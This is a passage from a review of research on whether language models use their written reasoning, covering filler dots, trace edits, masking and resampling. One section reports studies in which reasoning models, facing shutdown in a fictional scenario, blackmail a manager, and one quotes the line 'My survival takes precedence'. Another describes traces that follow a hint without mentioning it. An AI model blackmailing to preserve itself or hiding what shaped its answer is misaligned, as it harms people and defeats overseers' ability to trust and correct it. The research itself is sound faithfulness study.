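The intermediate values were readable in the hidden states at the dots, and copying the keys and values there from one question's run into another's moved the first question's answer far up the second's list of likely answers. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy that the model used the dots, because the copied keys and values favoured one particular wrong answer, which a general effect of having more text in the prompt couldn't do.

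The same method worked for values that the model had to calculate. The test used 409 pairs of equation problems that needed the same arithmetic but had different hidden values in the middle. Copying the entries at the dots moved the other problem's answer from 236th to 15th place. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but became the other problem's answer in only 6%, because the copying more often just spoiled the calculation.

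They then tested which dots mattered, using questions that asked for the sum of two atomic numbers. They paired questions that shared one element and differed in the other, and copied the entries from only some of the 53 filler positions. A position counts as "readable" if the number in question was the top number in the hidden state in more than 15% of examples.

| Number that differed | Positions copied | How many | Places gained by the other answer | Other answer given outright |
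|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | Readable ones | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The rest | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All | 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | Readable ones | 16 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The rest | 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

So the model stored each number mainly at a dozen or so of the dots. When the researchers set a stricter standard for "readable", fewer positions qualified and copying them had less effect. This suggests the model spread each number over several dots.

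### Would a ranking call a single dot expendable?

Once a model has read thirty dots, another dot is very easy to predict, so a ranking by surprisal would remove dots early. Deleting one dot out of a hundred should also have almost no effect on the answer. Accuracy on the Mozart-type questions was about the same from 100 to 500 filler tokens, so 99 would probably not be much worse than 100. ANS, which counts only the answer's likelihood, would then rank most of the dots as expendable too. JOINT might keep them a little longer, because deleting a dot with near-zero surprisal barely reduces the total surprisal.

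This is an inference, because Brauer and colleagues neither ranked the dots nor deleted them one at a time. A related test by Baherwani and colleagues also supports it. Qwen3-235B counted variables more accurately when the filler was animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers, so they copied hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying the states at one position made no meaningful difference, but copying them across the whole filler in an early layer recovered over 90% of the gap in accuracy. However, early hidden states still mostly represent the tokens themselves, so copying all of them was much like replacing the numbers with animal names.

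If the inference is right, a method could correctly find that deleting any single dot has little effect, even though deleting all of them would lower accuracy from about 72% to 54%. Greedy pruning would partly account for this, because each deletion would have a larger effect as fewer dots remained. But it would already have ranked the first few dots it deleted as expendable, and some of those might have held the age at which Mozart died.

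DeepSeek V3 got 31% of the systems of equations right without filler dots. In those runs, the intermediate values appeared at the position where the model writes the answer, in the same order as they had appeared across the dots in runs with filler. If the model gets a question right both with and without dots, we could delete every dot without changing the answer, because the model would do the same work at the answer position.

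In most of these experiments the researchers wrote the dots, but models can also benefit from filler they write themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when shown how. On the systems of equations, its accuracy in those attempts was 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler. These may have been easier cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

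The dots are weaker evidence about the words of an ordinary trace, since DeepSeek V3 didn't spread its intermediate values over many positions when it wrote out its steps. The dots show that a model can use tokens that seem expendable for a calculation, but not how often it uses words like "she" or "so" in this way.

### When deletion does too much damage

Deletion can also make an unused token look important. If we delete the decimal point from "3.5 litres", the text becomes "35 litres". The right answer will probably become less likely, but mainly because the number is now wrong. Deleting the second 24 from "24 clips in April, 48/2 = 24 clips in May" leaves text that is odd rather than false, and the model may do worse simply because it saw few sentences like that in training.

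Strange text can also make a model far too confident, as Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to a model's prediction, much as greedy pruning does. One model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, though "did" hardly seems to be the part of the question that mattered. A high likelihood after heavy pruning is therefore weak evidence that pruning has kept what the model used.

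One response is to retrain a model on the altered inputs. In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") for image classifiers. They removed the pixels that a ranking marked as important, trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. The new classifier has been trained on such images, but it may rely on different pixels from the old one. The student models in the pruning experiments have the same limitation.

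Hase, Xie and Bansal suggested in 2021 that developers train the model they want to explain on inputs with missing words from the start, so that such inputs are familiar to it. An existing chatbot would need further training, which might change how it uses its traces.

Odd text can still greatly change how recent models respond. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplications right when they ran it on their own machines with ten worked examples. When they added a list of animal names as filler, its accuracy fell to zero, and it wrote very long answers instead of short ones. The names contained no information about the multiplications, true or false. The researchers added words rather than deleting them, but a deletion could also change how a model responds, and a large drop in accuracy would then be little evidence of what the missing token contributed.

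Changing hidden states doesn't avoid the problem. Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head's output to zero can change the final scaling so much that the correct token's logit goes up, even when the head had been helping. They mainly replaced the head's output with its output on other text instead, which is a value that occurs in normal use. Ahmad and colleagues trust their straight-line fits only between the normal signal and its full reversal, because the response levels off beyond that range.

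For text, the closest equivalent is to replace a token with another that fits. Replacing "she" with "Natalia" in the clips trace leaves a normal sentence. But it also keeps a position where the model can compute, so if the model was using "she" like a dot, the replacement would hide that.

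## What do tests that edit the written reasoning show?

To find out whether a model relies on part of its trace, researchers often change that part and check whether the answer changes too. The common edits differ in how much of the original text they keep:

| Edit | What stays the same | What the model writes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | The text before the cut | Only the answer |
| Inserting a mistake | The text before the mistake | Usually the rest of the trace and the answer |
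| Paraphrasing | The meaning of the opening part, ideally | The rest of the trace and the answer |
| Changing numbers | The words around the numbers | Usually only the answer |
| Masking | All other text, at its original positions | Nothing, because researchers score the old answer |

When the model regenerates the rest of the trace after an edit, the test measures the edit's total effect. Masking measures the effect with the rest of the text held fixed. Truncating the trace shows only what the model would have answered if it had stopped there, so it measures neither effect.

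Tests with the same name can also edit the reasoning in different ways. When Lanham and colleagues insert a mistake, the model rewrites everything after it. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, swap one word for its antonym and keep the rest of the trace. Doing well on one test also does not reliably predict doing well on the others, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) optimised for one edit test at a time and found that the gains did not consistently carry over.

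### The first edit tests

Truncating a reasoning trace, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it became standard tests after Lanham and colleagues used them in 2023, along with the filler test described earlier. Their 175-billion-parameter model wrote short traces, averaging four sentences.

Removing the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Inserting a mistake into the trace changed roughly half of the answers on AQuA and 7% on the easiest science questions, averaged over the places where the researchers inserted it. In one AQuA problem, the model had to find 24% of 30%. The researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, and the model then worked out 6% and picked a wrong option.

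A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, accuracy was only one percentage point higher with a trace, but cutting the trace short changed more answers than on any other task except AQuA.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can more often predict the answer without the trace. They add that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reached its answers.

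### What later models do after an edit

The effect of model size is now less clear. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their reasoning steps more. It also cites a study of 13 models by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which larger models lost much less accuracy after researchers inserted errors into the reasoning. Both findings could be true, because a large model might normally follow its steps but recover well when one is wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what it writes next.

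Editing the trace seems to have much more effect when the model is less able to recall the answer. Resck and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to four small open models in eight languages. On questions that mainly tested knowledge, swapping one word in the trace changed the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models know less in Yoruba because they have seen far less Yoruba text, so the researchers think they depend more on what they have written. On mathematics and logic questions, languages differed much less. The Yoruba figures cover fewer cases because only 35% of Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English.

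If this explanation is right, an English answer may stay the same after the swap because the model fell back on memory, not because the word had no effect.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, recover from most edits to those traces. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of the open models they tested had solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, edited it and had the model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases the models still reached the right answer nearly every time. They might do worse on problems they can barely solve.

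The answer often stayed the same even though the trace changed a lot. After a wrong step, QwQ-32B's traces were 16% longer on average, and after the Wikipedia paragraph they were 167% longer. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were also more common in the sentences just after an edit.

These phrases seem to help. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" right after each edit. When the edit was the start of an unrelated train of thought, a tenth of the way into the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that the models usually got right by about 20 percentage points. For most other edits, the gain was a few points or less. As explained earlier, greedy pruning under JOINT tends to delete words like "Wait" early.

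Paraphrasing, which had been harmless in 2023, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases kept the content but cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. So wording that adds nothing to the content of a step can still affect what the model does next.

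*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes silent error correction, in which a model writes a wrong step but reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. Such cases are hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the step, read it and rejected it, or found the right value elsewhere.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to address this by checking whether a model's reasoning and answer agree. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of 12 open reasoning models' traces and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the model's position changed without explanation. But their definition of faithfulness also requires the flawed reasoning to change the model's conclusion. An output that identified the flaw and returned to the original answer would therefore count as unfaithful, even though the model must have processed the flawed text to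 identify the flaw.

Edits near the end of a trace often leave the final answer unchanged. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds the point in each trace from which the model would already give its final answer. On AIME 2025 problems, changing 20% of the numbers after that point left the answer intact in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the same share of numbers was changed before it.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one reasoning step at a time, removed everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer's logit exceeded that of the strongest alternative. Steps after the first 70% to 85% of the trace had little or negative effect on this margin. Google's Gemma answered 99% of one set of logic puzzles correctly, yet the margin grew by about half when its reasoning contained an error.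 Gemma could evidently solve these puzzles without a correct trace.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence of a trace by combining two edits. The first tests whether the sentence is necessary when the text before it is intact, and the second tests whether it is enough to support the answer when that text is unreliable.

To score a sentence $s$, they go through the following steps:

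1. Record the model's answer after the complete trace, $y^*$.
2. Make an altered sentence $s'$ by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If it has no numbers, delete it.
3. Make an altered context $C'$ by changing the numbers in all the sentences before $s$, which together are the context $C$.
4. Cut the trace after $s$, add "The final result is", and measure the probability of $y^*$. Do this for all four combinations of original and altered text.

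With $Q$ for the question, the two effects and the True-Thinking Score (TTS) are

$$\text{nec} = P(y^* \mid Q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid Q, C, s')$$

$$\text{suf} = P(y^* \mid Q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid Q, C', s')$$

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{nec}| + |\text{suf}|\right)$$

The absolute values are there because a wrong sentence can influence the answer as much as a right one.

Take the second sentence of the clips trace, "So she sold 24 clips in May." The altered version might have 25 instead, and the altered context might give 26 as the result of the division. Here are some invented probabilities of the answer 72:

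| Context | Sentence has 24 | Sentence has 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The necessity effect is 0.05, the sufficiency effect is 0.50 and the score is 0.275. Altering the context removes the backup copy of 24, so the score captures one kind of overdetermination that single deletions miss.

The researchers call a sentence decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the two changes in probability average at most half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60% of the sentences written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative sentences, but not in strict order of size.

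In the traces that a small DeepSeek model wrote for AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of sentences scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring sentences alternated within the same trace.

Most of the low-scoring sentences were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one, Nemotron3-Nano checked its simplification of an expression to cot *x*. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in cot *x* by less than one part in a hundred billion, apparently because it was certain of its answer before it wrote the check.

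### Removing half the trace

Zhao, Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model can still answer correctly without the low-scoring sentences as a group. They ranked the sentences in Nemotron3-Super-120B's MATH traces by score, removed some of them and gave the same model the shortened trace. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed up to half of the sentences, starting with the lowest-scoring. When they removed the highest-scoring sentences instead, accuracy fell quickly.

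This is better evidence than the student models discussed earlier could give, because the model that wrote the trace also reads the shortened version. Removing many low-scoring sentences together also did little harm, which rules out one worry about single edits.

However, the remaining half may contain the answer, as in the tests that removed the middle of a trace. In an altered context, a late sentence such as "So the total is 72" may contain the only correct number, so it would score high even if the model had already worked out the total. Removing the highest-scoring sentences would then mostly remove places the model can copy the answer from.

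The researchers write of other pruning methods that reaching the same answer with a shorter trace doesn't show that the pruned steps had no causal role.

They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its traces with the lower-scoring half of the sentences removed. The paper reports that this shortened the model's reasoning by 66%, but its table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488 on MATH, which is a cut of one third. The 66% seems to be the share that remained. The cut on GSM8K was 20%. Accuracy stayed at 88% on MATH and rose from 76% to 87% on GSM8K.

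### Why a sentence with a low score may still have been used

Changing the numbers in a sentence leaves most of it intact. For example, if "Check: 48 + 24 = 72" becomes "Check: 49 + 23 = 74", the sentence still has the word "Check", the form of an addition, and as many positions at which the model can compute. If the original mattered because it prompted a check or provided those positions, the altered sentence may work just as well. The model may also detect that 49 + 23 isn't 74 and not use the sentence. The test would then give a low score to text that the model had processed closely enough to find the error.

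Cutting the trace after each sentence causes a different problem, because it can understate the importance of early sentences. Suppose the model begins a long geometry problem with "Let's try similar triangles." If it had to answer immediately, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.01 with or without that sentence. The sentence would score close to zero, although the choice of method may have determined everything that followed. This might partly explain why later sentences scored higher on average.

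At the other extreme, the model may already give the answer a probability near 1, so even an edit to text it used may barely change that probability. Altering the context should help here, but it changes only numbers, so the probability will stay near 1 if the model can get 72 directly from the question.

The True-Thinking Score also resembles the rankings it might be used to check. Like ANS, it measures the probability of an existing answer after an edit, so the two may agree only because they measure nearly the same thing. For a sentence without numbers, the necessity part of the score is leave-one-out deletion from a trace that stops at that sentence. A low score is therefore not independent confirmation that an expendable token did nothing.

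Finally, each score covers a whole sentence, so we can't tell from it whether the model used "she" in a sentence where it also used 24. Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe the method as an approximate probe that may miss some causal routes. I read their decorative sentences as ones whose numbers barely affect an immediate answer, which is a much narrower claim than that the model ignored those sentences.

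### Masking spans to find the steps that matter

Some researchers score parts of a trace to improve training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Usually every token in a solution gets equal credit, so "Let me think" gets as much as the key calculation. Masking is one way to divide the credit more sensibly.

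*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) replaces a short span of the reasoning, such as an equation or a sentence, with padding tokens and measures how much the log probability of the answer falls. Unlike deletion, this keeps every other token in its original position. But models rarely if ever see padding in the middle of a text during training, so the unfamiliar input may cause some of the fall.

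They scored 13,737 spans from GSM8K solutions and classed 10.9% as critical. Chains of calculation were 11.2 times as common among critical spans as among low-importance ones, while phrases like "let *x* be" were less common. The cut-off for "critical" was a drop of 500, which seems far too large for the log probability of a short number, so the order of the scores is more useful than their size.

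Masking made the answer more likely for 3.5% of the spans, which Khandoga and colleagues call distractors. Wrong solutions contained 76% of the distractors but 83% of all the spans, so distractors were slightly rarer in wrong solutions than in the full set. Khandoga and colleagues nevertheless take the 76% figure as a sign that wordy reasoning goes with failure.

One of their examples illustrates the trouble with reading low scores as idleness. A man at a buffet with 36 dishes avoids mango, and the model works out how many dishes he can eat. These are four of the nine spans in its solution:

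| Span | Fall when masked |
|---|---|
| Fresh mango: 1/6 × 36 = 6 dishes | 806 |
| Total with mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes | 646 |
| 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| He can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

The subtraction that produces the answer, 28, has the lowest score of the nine. The researchers suggest this is because the subtraction is mechanical once the model knows how many dishes contain mango. Another likely reason is that the next sentence repeats the 28, so the model can copy it from there. But the model probably got the 28 in that sentence from the subtraction.

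When they used the scores to weight tokens during training, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about one percentage point compared with equal weights, for each of three small models. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy. So the scores pick out text that is useful to train on, at least in mathematics, though the same method didn't help with writing code. They also compared their weights with random ones, but not with weights based on entropy.

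### Entropy and masking on the same traces

A direct comparison comes from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. They mask one token at a time and compare the model's probabilities for the answer before and after:

$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\left(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution over possible answer tokens with the complete trace, and $P^{(t)}$ is the same distribution with token $t$ masked. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. If $I_t$ is small, masking token $t$ has little effect, because it can change the probability of any set of answers by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$. For example, if $I_t$ is 0.0002, the change is at most one percentage point. This limit applies only to masking the token while the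 rest of the text stays fixed, but the researchers describe such tokens more broadly as having no influence on the outcome.

To check the scores, they needed a test that lets the later text change. They took 500 traces by Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice at that position, and had the model write the rest, always picking the most probable token. If a correct answer became wrong, they counted the original token as causal. They then counted how many of these causal tokens each score ranked near the top.

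Masking found substantially more of them than entropy did, in both small and large shares of the top-ranked tokens. So for these traces, masking with the text held fixed was a better guide to total effects than entropy, which only describes the model's uncertainty.

The test itself may partly explain why entropy did poorly. In the clips trace, the entropy at the 4 in the restated 24 is close to zero, but the test still replaces the 4 with the model's second choice, perhaps a 5, and the model may then calculate with 25. The 4 counts as causal even though the model would hardly ever have written anything else. This is the right result for our question, because the model did use the 4. But the test tries only one replacement and one continuation per token, so it can miss causal tokens, including any whose replacement the model later corrects for.

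Li, Kang and colleagues also tried scoring each masked token by the fall in the average log likelihood of the existing answer, which is ANS divided by the answer's length. They found fewer causal tokens this way than by comparing whole distributions. They think a single likelihood misses changes in how probable the other answers are. The result doesn't carry over directly to greedy pruning, which deletes tokens instead of masking them and scores the remaining tokens again after each deletion. Still, it suggests that the answer's likelihood is a fairly weak way to detect tokens with a total effect, even when the researcher intervenes on each one.

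## What do tests that resample the continuation show?

Resampling means cutting a trace and letting the model write the rest again, usually many times. Li, Kang and colleagues generated one continuation for each replaced token. With dozens of continuations, researchers can estimate how much a change at the cut shifts the chance of each final answer.

Resampling the continuation measures a change's total effect on the answer, including any effect through the text the model writes next. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's greedy pruning method excludes that indirect effect because it holds the later text fixed.

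### Comparing a sentence with its alternatives

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and for each problem took one trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

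To score a sentence $S_i$, they go through these steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including $S_i$, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and do the same, so that the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place and then everything after it.
3. Set aside the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the answers in the remaining runs with those from step 1.

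The score, which they call counterfactual importance, is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\right)$$

Here $A$ is the answer in runs that contain $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer in runs where the model wrote a different sentence instead. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median in the data.

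Step 3 can change the score a lot. Suppose 80% of runs with the sentence end in the right answer and 20% in one wrong answer. When the sentence is removed, the model writes an equivalent one in 90 of 100 runs, and those runs have the same 80/20 split. In the other ten it writes something different, and only four of those end in the right answer. The score is about 0.005 over all 100 runs and 0.38 over the ten that differ.

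Runs that start after one sentence also start before the next, so each set of continuations is used twice. A trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if the new endings are about as long as the old ones.

### Plans score higher than calculations

Sentences that make a plan, express doubt, or backtrack had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model based on Llama.

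In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It begins by multiplying five digits by four, which would give the wrong answer, 20. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. The many sentences of arithmetic that follow give 419,430 and then the right answer, 19.

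Greedy pruning and resampling seem to give opposite results because pruning scores a fixed text, while resampling has the model write a new continuation. Pruning keeps numbers and equations longest and removes narration at about the average rate. If we delete the decision in sentence 13 from the finished text, the answer remains probable because the conversion to decimal is still there. Deleting a number from the conversion makes the next line hard to predict. If we remove the decision and resample, however, the model may never convert the number at all. If we remove only one line of the arithmetic, the model will probably write that line again, because the plan is still in the text.

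So both findings can be right, because greedy pruning finds the tokens whose removal would make the existing text less probable, while resampling finds the sentences at which the model might have continued differently.

The researchers' other test on the same traces supports this explanation. They stopped the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. In this test, calculations mattered most, and sentence 13 was missed altogether. The model and the traces were the same, so the ranking changed because the model could not go on reasoning.

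Resampling also shows how a sentence affects later ones. In a problem about page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. Yet JOINT can rank a "Wait" among the first tokens to delete, as calculated earlier.

### Removed content often comes back

If we remove a sentence and let the model continue writing, it can write the same thing three sentences later. The answers may then hardly change, even if the model needs that content to reach them.

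Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore remove content repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match to it in the new text, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then use only runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the cut:

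$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A)\right)$$

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. With the ordinary score, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. With the stricter score, plans stood out as more important, while sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect, scoring 0.001 to 0.003. Those sentences were also the easiest to remove, taking one to four rounds.

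The high score for plans arises partly because the measure selects runs by their later text. A run in which nothing like "threaten to expose the affair" ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason for its absence. The selection can therefore create a difference that the original sentence did not cause. The low score for sentences about survival is more convincing, because the same selection would tend to raise it.

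When an expendable token has a small total effect, there are at least two possible explanations. The model's computation may not depend on the token's content, or it may depend on it so much that the model writes that content again.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Most of the edits in the previous section put foreign text into a trace, such as a wrong step the researchers had made up. Macar and colleagues tested whether it matters that the text is foreign. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point and kept the new sentences with the intended meaning.

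Foreign sentences, which the model did not write itself, barely changed how often it blackmailed or reported someone. Resampled sentences changed this much more, and in some cases stopped the behaviour completely. This suggests that the small effect of a foreign sentence can understate the effect of a similar sentence that the model writes itself.

But the resampled sentences may also have been more specific. After a passage about using a stolen passcode, the model generated "However, that's speculative", while the handwritten equivalent was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A sentence that fits its context may have more effect on the text that follows, whoever wrote it.

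The researchers also looked at the text just after each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model continued as if nothing had been inserted.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

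In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored the resampled sentences most often. Their average effect was still slightly larger than that of the others (3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59, on a scale from 0 to 5). Since likelihood-based rankings come mostly from mathematics, edit tests on mathematical traces may not greatly understate the effects.

### How often does a step change the odds?

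Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Write $s$ for the question and the trace so far, and $a$ for the next step. Then

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that a continuation from $s$ ends in the model's original answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the model writes $a$. Unlike the KL divergence, the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, can be negative, which happens when a step makes that answer less likely. It is also unaffected by shifts in probability among the other answers.

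In one geometry trace, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first time, the suspected mistake is in the problem setup, and the probability of the model's final answer doesn't change. The second time, it is in the coordinates of point A, where the model finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, and language models that judge importance from the text alone often miss steps like the second.

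To see how common such jumps are, the researchers took 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks and had three small Qwen3 models answer each one ten times. They split the traces at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Detecting a change of that size between two neighbouring steps would take about 392 continuations, so fifty are too few. The researchers therefore assumed that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and they pooled the continuations on each side of a possible jump.

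Qwen3-1.7B has a thinking mode, in which it writes long traces before answering. With that mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth. With it on, the share was about 0.5%.

These shares are probably somewhat too low. In simulations, the method found about three quarters of 20-point jumps and half of 15-point jumps. The researchers also dropped jumps they couldn't attribute to a single step, and keeping those would have raised the total by about a third. Even so, most steps did not noticeably change the likely outcome.

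Few steps are consequential partly because the model was often likely to answer correctly from the start. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every step, compared with 24% with it off. If the original answer already has a probability of 95%, no step can raise it by ten points. Responses to GSM8K and MATH problems contained a consequential step less often than responses to harder competition problems. Greedy pruning's rankings come largely from GSM8K, so resampling those traces would probably find few important steps, whether pruning keeps them or not.

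The type of step that matters also varies more than the results for planning suggest. In correct answers without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks mattered most often, but with thinking mode, expressions of doubt and calculations did. Du and colleagues used a much smaller model than Bogdan and colleagues, so the difference may come from how reliably each model calculates. If a model often makes arithmetic mistakes, each correct line improves its chances of reaching the right answer.

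### Many small effects

A step can also fall below the threshold because it is one of many that each contribute a little. Eighty steps that each add half a percentage point can raise an answer's probability from 50% to 90%, yet none would count as consequential.

Macar and colleagues found something like this with misleading hints. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hinted traces also contained "Wait" 30% less often. No single sentence accounted for the hint's influence, so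 a test of one sentence at a time could find that each had little effect.

The thinking version of Qwen3-1.7B also reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

### A required step with zero advantage

Suppose a model has to evaluate the logical expression "(True and not False) and (False or True)". It writes that the left bracket is true, that the right bracket is true, and then that the whole expression is true. If it had written that the left bracket was false, it would probably have got the answer wrong, but a capable model never writes that. Wherever we cut the trace and resample from there, the model writes an equivalent line and gets the right answer, so every step has an advantage of zero.

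Du and colleagues describe a case like this and don't consider it a flaw, because the step adds nothing to our ability to predict the outcome. That is reasonable if we want to know where the outcome was decided, but it doesn't tell us whether the model used the step. Here, the model may well have read "true" from the line about the left bracket when it wrote the last line.

The researchers also prove a formula that explains how this happens. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes step $a$ next, and let $\bar{Q}$ be the average probability of the original answer when it writes anything else. Then

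$$V(s) = \pi\, Q(s,a) + (1-\pi)\,\bar{Q}$$

and subtracting this from $Q(s,a)$ gives

$$A(s,a) = (1-\pi)\left(Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}\right)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the difference the step makes compared with its alternatives. The advantage is that difference multiplied by the probability of writing an alternative.

The formula also holds for single tokens. For example, the digit 4 in the restated 24 has a probability of 0.99. Suppose the model answers 72 in 95% of runs with the 4 and in 10% of runs with any other digit. The 4 then raises the probability of answering 72 by 0.85, but its advantage is only 0.0085.

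There is a direct link to surprisal here. The difference in the bracket can't exceed 1 in size, and $\pi = e^{-I}$, where $I$ is the surprisal, so

$$|A(s,a)| \le 1 - e^{-I} \le I$$

A token with a surprisal of 0.01 can't have an advantage above 0.01, however heavily the model relies on it. So when a ranking marks a token as expendable because its surprisal is low, resampling is bound to show almost no advantage, and that result is not independent evidence that the model didn't use the token.

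Counterfactual importance compares the step only with real alternatives, so it would reveal the 0.85. But those alternatives are rare in the cases where this comparison matters. If 99% of continuations contain an equivalent step, 100 runs give one usable comparison on average. Getting ten would take about 1,000 runs, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable with fewer than ten. Du and colleagues did not calculate counterfactual importance, because it is hard to decide whether two differently worded steps differ in meaning.

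Low importance under resampling doesn't show that text is causally irrelevant. Text can have low importance because the model didn't use it, but also because the model would have written something equivalent or made up for the loss later.

### Forks at single tokens

Scoring whole sentences can hide the token at which reasoning traces diverge. If the model writes "48 × 2 = 96" instead of "48/2 = 24", only the operator and the result change. A similarity filter might treat the two sentences as the same and discard the most informative run.

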